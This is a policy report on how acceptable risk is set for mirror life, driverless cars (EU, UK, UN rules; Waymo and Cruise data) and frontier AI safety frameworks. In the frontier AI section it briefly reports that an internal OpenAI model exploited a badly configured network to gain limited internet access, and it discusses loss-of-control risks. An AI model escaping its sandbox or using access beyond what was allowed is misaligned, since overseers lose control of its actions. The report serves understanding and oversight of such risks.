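In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries proposed that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thus rejected the kind of safeguard Asilomar had relied on, weakened bacteria.

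There are good reasons for the stricter position. Researchers could test recombinant DNA in a strain they had studied for fifty years, whereas the first mirror bacterium would itself be the hazard. They can still learn something without making one, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules. The world also appears to lose less by abstaining. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have deprived it of a source of human insulin, whereas WHO sees few benefits from mirror life beyond scientific curiosity and thinks chemists could make enough mirror-image molecules for medicine without it.

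Cara (2026) collected researchers' views in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* One researcher did not take the threat seriously at all because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. Another, Richard Robinson of Cornell University, pointed out that nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would be viable outside controlled conditions.

As of late 2026, the proposal depends mainly on voluntary restraint, as the 1974 pause did. According to United Nations University, a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General has called for a global forum to set "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that it will become feasible in 10 to 30 years and describe the policy discussions as still emerging.

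The main dispute is over where research should stop. Some scientists would forbid making a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery cells use to make proteins, because it could be a decisive step towards a living mirror cell. But it could also be a convenient way to make mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down.

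## Automated driving: how safe is safe enough for release

Unlike a mirror bacterium, a driverless car has an existing counterpart in the human driver, whose crashes governments have counted for decades. Nearly every level of acceptable risk that governments have written for automated driving is therefore set relative to a human driver, but the levels differ in which human driver is meant and what would count as proof.

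### The levels on paper

The earliest of these levels came from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel that the transport minister appointed in 2016. It held that the state should license automated cars only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Using cars that passed this test became "an ethical imperative", according to the summary in *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017). The test compares total harm, so a car could cause accidents that no human would cause and still pass if it prevented more of the accidents that humans do cause. The commission's rules were only advisory.

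The European Union made a similar comparison binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driving system to be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as more risk overall than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. An annex gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for cars, buses and trucks. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

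The figure equals one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to confirm it. The EU also limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars each ran for ten hours a day, they would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, or about three years if the manufacturer added another 1,500 cars each year. The manufacturer could therefore confirm the level only after release, although the cap kept the number of cars small in the meantime.

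In March 2026 the EU began to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h while they park and requires them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cross their path. A standard close to zero is realistic at that speed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had warned against basing the acceptable level of risk for parking on old national accident data for several kinds of vehicle. Parked and slowly moving cars rarely kill anyone, so an average that includes fast roads could allow car parks to become more dangerous. ETSC also wanted manufacturers to improve on the current safety record.

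Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer. The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport published a draft in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final text should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026), which follows parliamentary business, reports that the government expects the full set of rules by late 2027.

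The United Nations forum that writes common vehicle rules began with a narrow case, systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

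The UN rules give no number for acceptable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a UN session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass marks.

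The United States has no federal minimum for how safely an automated system must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards. In September 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced plans to revise some of these standards for vehicles without manual controls, but only for parts such as windscreen wipers and lamps. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes, and it can investigate them and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

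| Level | Human yardstick | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human drivers overall | Advice only |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Manual driving in comparable services | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| British Act, 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | Principles still in draft |
| UN rules, 2026 | A competent and careful driver | Adopted in June, expected to take effect in early 2027 |
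| US federal policy | None | Crash reports and recalls |

### Which human driver?

The average driver is a composite that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles (an invented figure). The other 98% of miles then account for 70% of the deaths, so the death rate for sober driving is

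0.70 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 71% of the average.

A driverless car that was as safe as the average driver would be about 40% more dangerous than a sober driver. A passenger who switched to it from a taxi with a sober driver would face a higher risk, even though the car met the standard.

Britain's Law Commissions, in their review, offered three possible standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The government later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired, and others doubted that the cars could meet it. In workshops for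 the Department for Transport, members of the public were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver.

A crash rate is also harder to calculate for a stricter benchmark, such as a careful driver. Governments know roughly how many miles all drivers cover and how often they crash, but nobody records how many of those miles people drive carefully. In its tests before release, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

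The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. British trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle met the target, some local collision records were unreliable, and the results would arrive only after the minister had to decide. The draft therefore describes how a vehicle should behave, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Examiners can test this behaviour on a track, in simulation and on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would be compared with a driver skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

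Good driving behaviour is a proxy for few injuries. The department argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible for mistakes that examiners know from human drivers, but less certain for mistakes that only a machine would make, because a list of errors drawn from human driving may not include them.

### Why test miles could not settle it

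Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how much driving a developer would need to prove a car's safety directly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they started from the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance without a death needed to show that driverless cars were no worse than people would be

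3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would take twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

Even a fleet of good cars could easily have a fatal crash within 275 million miles. The developer would then have to estimate the death rate. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to show that they were safer, and would still have a one in five chance of failing to do so.

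Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer needs far fewer miles to measure them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Their estimates of billions of miles are for cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and a much larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. But they were right that no developer could prove a modest reduction in deaths before release. They recommended other ways to test the cars, along with rules that regulators could change as they learned more.

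### The price of waiting

A regulator who insists on near-perfect cars also has to count the deaths that human drivers cause in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They compared these options across 500 possible futures because nobody knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or how fast the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved more than half a million over several decades.

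The result depends heavily on what happens after release. Suppose, to simplify, that American roads would see 40,000 deaths a year with only human drivers, and that driverless cars cover a tenth of all miles. Cars that are 10% safer would then save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. Those first 400 lives matter less than how early release affects the arrival of the safer cars. If experience on the road brings the safer cars forward by a year, early release looks very good. If an early disaster leads the public to reject driverless cars and delays the safer ones by two years, the loss is 7,200 lives, as many as the early cars would save in eighteen years.

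Kalra and Groves did not build this sort of backlash into their estimates, although they recognised that people might tolerate a machine's mistakes less than a person's. Their model also assumed that the cars were 10% safer at release. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, a developer's cars would have to drive about 50 billion miles to demonstrate a 10% lower death rate. A regulator who followed the policy would therefore have to approve cars on other evidence, and might approve some that were less safe than human drivers.

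Surveys suggest that a 10% improvement in safety would not satisfy the public. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China what levels of traffic risk they would accept, some for self-driving cars and others for cars with human drivers. The answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also called *How safe is safe enough?*, traced part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car only slightly safer than the average driver seem less safe than driving themselves.

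Repeated surveys of other technologies have shown that people's answers to hypothetical questions about risk can be unstable. People may also become less demanding after a few driverless taxi rides. But experts have voiced similar expectations. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks that a growing service has "gotta be magnitudes safer" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

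### Cruise

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, did lose public trust after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, the company at first did not show officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors ended its funding of the taxi business in December 2024.

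By its own figures, Cruise had met a comparative standard. Using a benchmark from university researchers, it had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers in similar conditions. A million miles was far too little to estimate a death rate, but the permits did not depend on the crash rate. California acted because of one event and because it could no longer rely on what the company told it. A regulator that judges safety cases has to trust the companies that write them, so losing that trust was at least as serious as the software fault.

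The damage spread less than some people had feared. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and by November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week. The episode shows that an early failure can ruin a company, but it is weak evidence that such a failure would turn the public against the whole technology.

### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and publishes the data, so other researchers can check the results. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

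Chance cannot explain a gap that large. It might move a count of 182 to between about 156 and 210, which would make the reduction 79 to 85%. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the counts were about 3 for Waymo and 58 for people. With only three events, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, but that would still be a reduction of about 85%. These cars therefore appear to meet even the survey respondents' demand, at least for injuries, since people had between five and six times as many injury crashes and about nineteen times as many serious ones.

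The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. By early 2025 at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, both of them after another road user ran into a Waymo that was stopped or slowing down. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, as it does for human drivers, so these belong in the total. With two deaths in n miles, the 95% upper bound is about 6.3/n:

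6.3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

Even if there were no others, the record would be consistent with a death rate twice the human average of 1.09, or with a far lower one. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

There are still good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Deaths and serious injuries tend to come from the same kinds of crash, and Waymo's cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. When the company simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a company's simulation of its own product is no substitute for a measured death rate, and it is an assumption that fewer serious injuries will mean fewer deaths.

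There may soon be enough data to show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate is 80% below the average, 580 million miles would give nearly a nine in ten chance of showing that they are safer. That is about twice what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Detecting a 20% improvement would take billions of miles.

The analysis so far treats Waymo's 271 million miles as if one unchanged system had driven them. Waymo has changed its software and vehicles many times over those miles, and Reimer warns that the older miles may reflect a different technology. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them by software version would leave too few for each version to analyse. Both points are fair. The record is good evidence that Waymo's process for releasing new versions has worked so far, but it does not measure the risk of the next version.

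### How the comparison changes the result

The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The table gives crashes with a reported injury per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

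Waymo's cars had nearly the same crash rate in Atlanta as in Los Angeles, but the reduction relative to human drivers looks much larger in Atlanta because the human benchmark there is 2.6 times as high. A national average would not show this difference. Waymo adjusts each benchmark towards the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

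Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. It has to report even minor contact itself, whereas NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

Analysts also have to count crashes the same way for Waymo and human drivers. In 2022 Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses the vehicle count for comparison because its own record counts only the miles and crashes of Waymo vehicles. Using the crash count by mistake would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are. An analyst who made this mistake and also left out the correction for unreported crashes would still find that Waymo had about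 half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

Comparing automated cars with human drivers in newer cars is a harder test, since newer cars have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. By those figures, the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than the general fleet. The choice of comparison therefore matters for an automated car that is slightly safer than average, but hardly affects the result for one that is ten times safer.

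The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different measure. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to the headline of CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own count of injury crashes there is 84% below the benchmark.

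None of these comparisons identifies who caused a crash. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes*, an outside review of 45 serious crashes in 2025, found that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because the driving software made an error. The results also cover only one company, so they do not show that a competitor's cars are safe.

### Closed lanes and police signals

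On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a stretch of freeway near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In another incident, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

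Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars entered freeway work zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It changed its software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but between 1 October and 9 November its cars entered closed lanes another eleven times (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The two new recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed lanes and the other for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November Waymo had fixed one of the two problems and was still working on the other.

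None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count toward a crash rate. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has too few miles for a useful result. The 82% reduction and the freeway ban are compatible because the company measured injuries on city streets, while the DMV was worried about people repairing a freeway.

Eleven harmless incidents are also weak evidence that the behaviour is harmless. If each entry into a closed lane is an independent trial, a collision could still follow in up to about one case in four. The people at risk would be road workers on foot, who gain nothing from the ride and cannot tell from an average across all road users that their own risk has risen. Because Waymo's cars share software, a fault that makes one car misread a row of cones can affect thousands at once, a common-cause failure that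 does not arise when a single human driver makes the same mistake.

California dealt with the problem by reversing one step of a staged deployment. Waymo had started offering freeway rides to the public in the state only a year earlier, after years of testing. The DMV could bar the cars from freeways without taking them off city streets, where their record was good. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

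A standard based on behaviour would have addressed both faults. Britain's draft principles require a vehicle to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Before a car carried any passengers, examiners could close a lane on a test track or have someone dressed as a police officer signal the car to stop. They would need a few hundred well-chosen trials to find a common fault of this kind, compared with hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure a death rate.

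## Frontier AI: the thresholds now in force

Regulators can compare a driverless car with a human driver, but they have nothing similar to compare with the harms people most fear from frontier AI, such as help with making a biological weapon or a system that escapes its developer's control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments let companies set their own limits. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, at first signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would explain when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, according to the UK government's announcement. In the most extreme circumstances, a company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

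The companies promised to take advice on their thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds and to decide together when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards.

### From an ability to a safeguard

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. These thresholds are a proxy for risk, because developers can test what a model can do but have no record from which to estimate how often people will use it to cause a disaster.

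Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the oldest of these frameworks. In the 2025 version, one threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested this by asking small groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had the model scored 63%.

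For an earlier model, Anthropic had reasoned that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significantly to it. The result for Opus 4 was just inside the acceptable range, but each average was uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. At the extremes, the true ratio could have been

50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 or 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3.

The trial therefore could not show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that it could not rule this out, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block conversations about making such weapons. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

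OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies accepted extra burdens based on inconclusive tests, so their thresholds had some practical effect.

Someone with a good written plan may still fail to carry out an attack. To calculate risk from a test score, a company would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail in the laboratory and how often the safeguards would stop them. The NRC can state the assumption that links its surrogate measure, core damage frequency, to cancer deaths, but Anthropic's policy did not specify a level of risk for its threshold to represent.

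### How the frameworks describe acceptable risk

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

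Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company doesn't state a tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but that outsiders can't examine it or notice when it becomes laxer.

The scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of standard, which draws on an earlier proposal that one of them led. They also measure what a company has written down, and it may do more or less than that. Even so, a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow audits and board committees from other industries, but nobody has yet worked out how to estimate the risk from a frontier model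 reliably. Low scores for risk tolerance may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge as much as reluctance.

Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse for other gaps. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Several companies also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. The idea behind this is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. It is a sensible measure for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But the risks accumulate. If each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the risk that existed before it, every company can call its own contribution small, while the total grows by a factor of

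1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

### Revisions under pressure

A threshold constrains a company little until a model approaches it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and few organisations could keep out such insiders, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

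When OpenAI revised its framework a month earlier, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and check that relaxing the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions restrict the exception, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

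Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training or release if it could not put in place the safeguards that its thresholds required. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. In place of the commitment, it separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular reports on risk. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

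The argument from competition is partly right, because a pause by one company might do little to slow the field. But every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop development when it reaches its threshold. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 stopped together, but they were few and were not competing commercially. Anthropic's decision suggests that a company will find it hard to keep a promise to halt if its competitors are not bound by it too.

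The next case concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

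METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published its own findings five days earlier. Anthropic had given METR's researchers "employee-like access", according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

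METR thus reported an acceleration that had already happened, while Anthropic relied mainly on one it expected. The two statements may be compatible, since progress on well-specified tasks is only part of AI research. Outsiders can do little to check, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's summary.

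Acting on an expectation is more cautious than waiting for firm measurements, which may come too late for a company to prepare if AI research is speeding up. But an expectation is harder to audit than a test result, and under the policy as revised in February, crossing the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fall short.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic has essentially answered that one company cannot solve the problem alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down. In a draft federal bill, the company proposed letting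 the government block models above a stated level of harm, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Companies do still pause sometimes. Lorica reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to gain limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. The incident involved loss of control, an area where Stelling and colleagues had found the frameworks especially weak because most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

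### What the law leaves to developers

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over models; and harmful manipulation.

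A company must write its own acceptance criteria for each risk. It must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain why a model below a given tier poses an acceptable risk, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

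The developer therefore proposes the level, but must justify it to the EU's AI Office, which receives the framework. NRC's 2026 rule for new reactors works in a similar way, but NRC's staff have decades of experience with reactors and several established measures to compare a proposal with, while the AI Office has no comparable experience or measures for AI.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers more freedom. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so one company could tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could comply.

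The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of a precise limit are easier to detect. The Delaney clause gave food companies a similar reason not to test their additives.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the approach behind SB 53. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. Later laws can then use what the state has learned. This is a sensible way to collect evidence,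 but in the meantime each company decides how much risk everyone else will bear.

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that went further than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so the state would have had a say in what was reasonable. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December dropped this ban and largely followed California's law. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*. Developers in all three states still choose how much risk to accept.

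### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law that sets an acceptable level of risk for frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

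The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour through "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that turning these steps into law over time "may make sense". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

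Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as it claims. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the auditor would need a standard, and the accord leaves that standard to the companies.

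Opinion on the accord is divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Lorica is wary of new regulation but thinks companies should not write their own rules, and warns about auditors who depend on their clients for income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and those agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments.

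The government may already be applying its own limit on acceptable risk in private. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, which annoyed smaller developers. Without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot tell how much risk officials accept or whether they treat every company alike.

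### Who should set the level?

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit but has no law on the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, and the first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, says decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

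HSE had refused to leave the same decision about nuclear power to experts, and the case for public control is stronger for AI. The companies that set the thresholds have expertise, but they also profit from releasing the models, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not their customers.

Several of the other gaps concern what a government would need in order to enforce an acceptable level of risk. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a release. A threshold would change little without these.

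| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable level | What governments add |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developer | Advice |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developer, with reasons | A list of risks to cover, and review by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | A definition of catastrophe, and fines for breaking one's own framework |
| New York and Illinois laws | Developer | Rules similar to California's |
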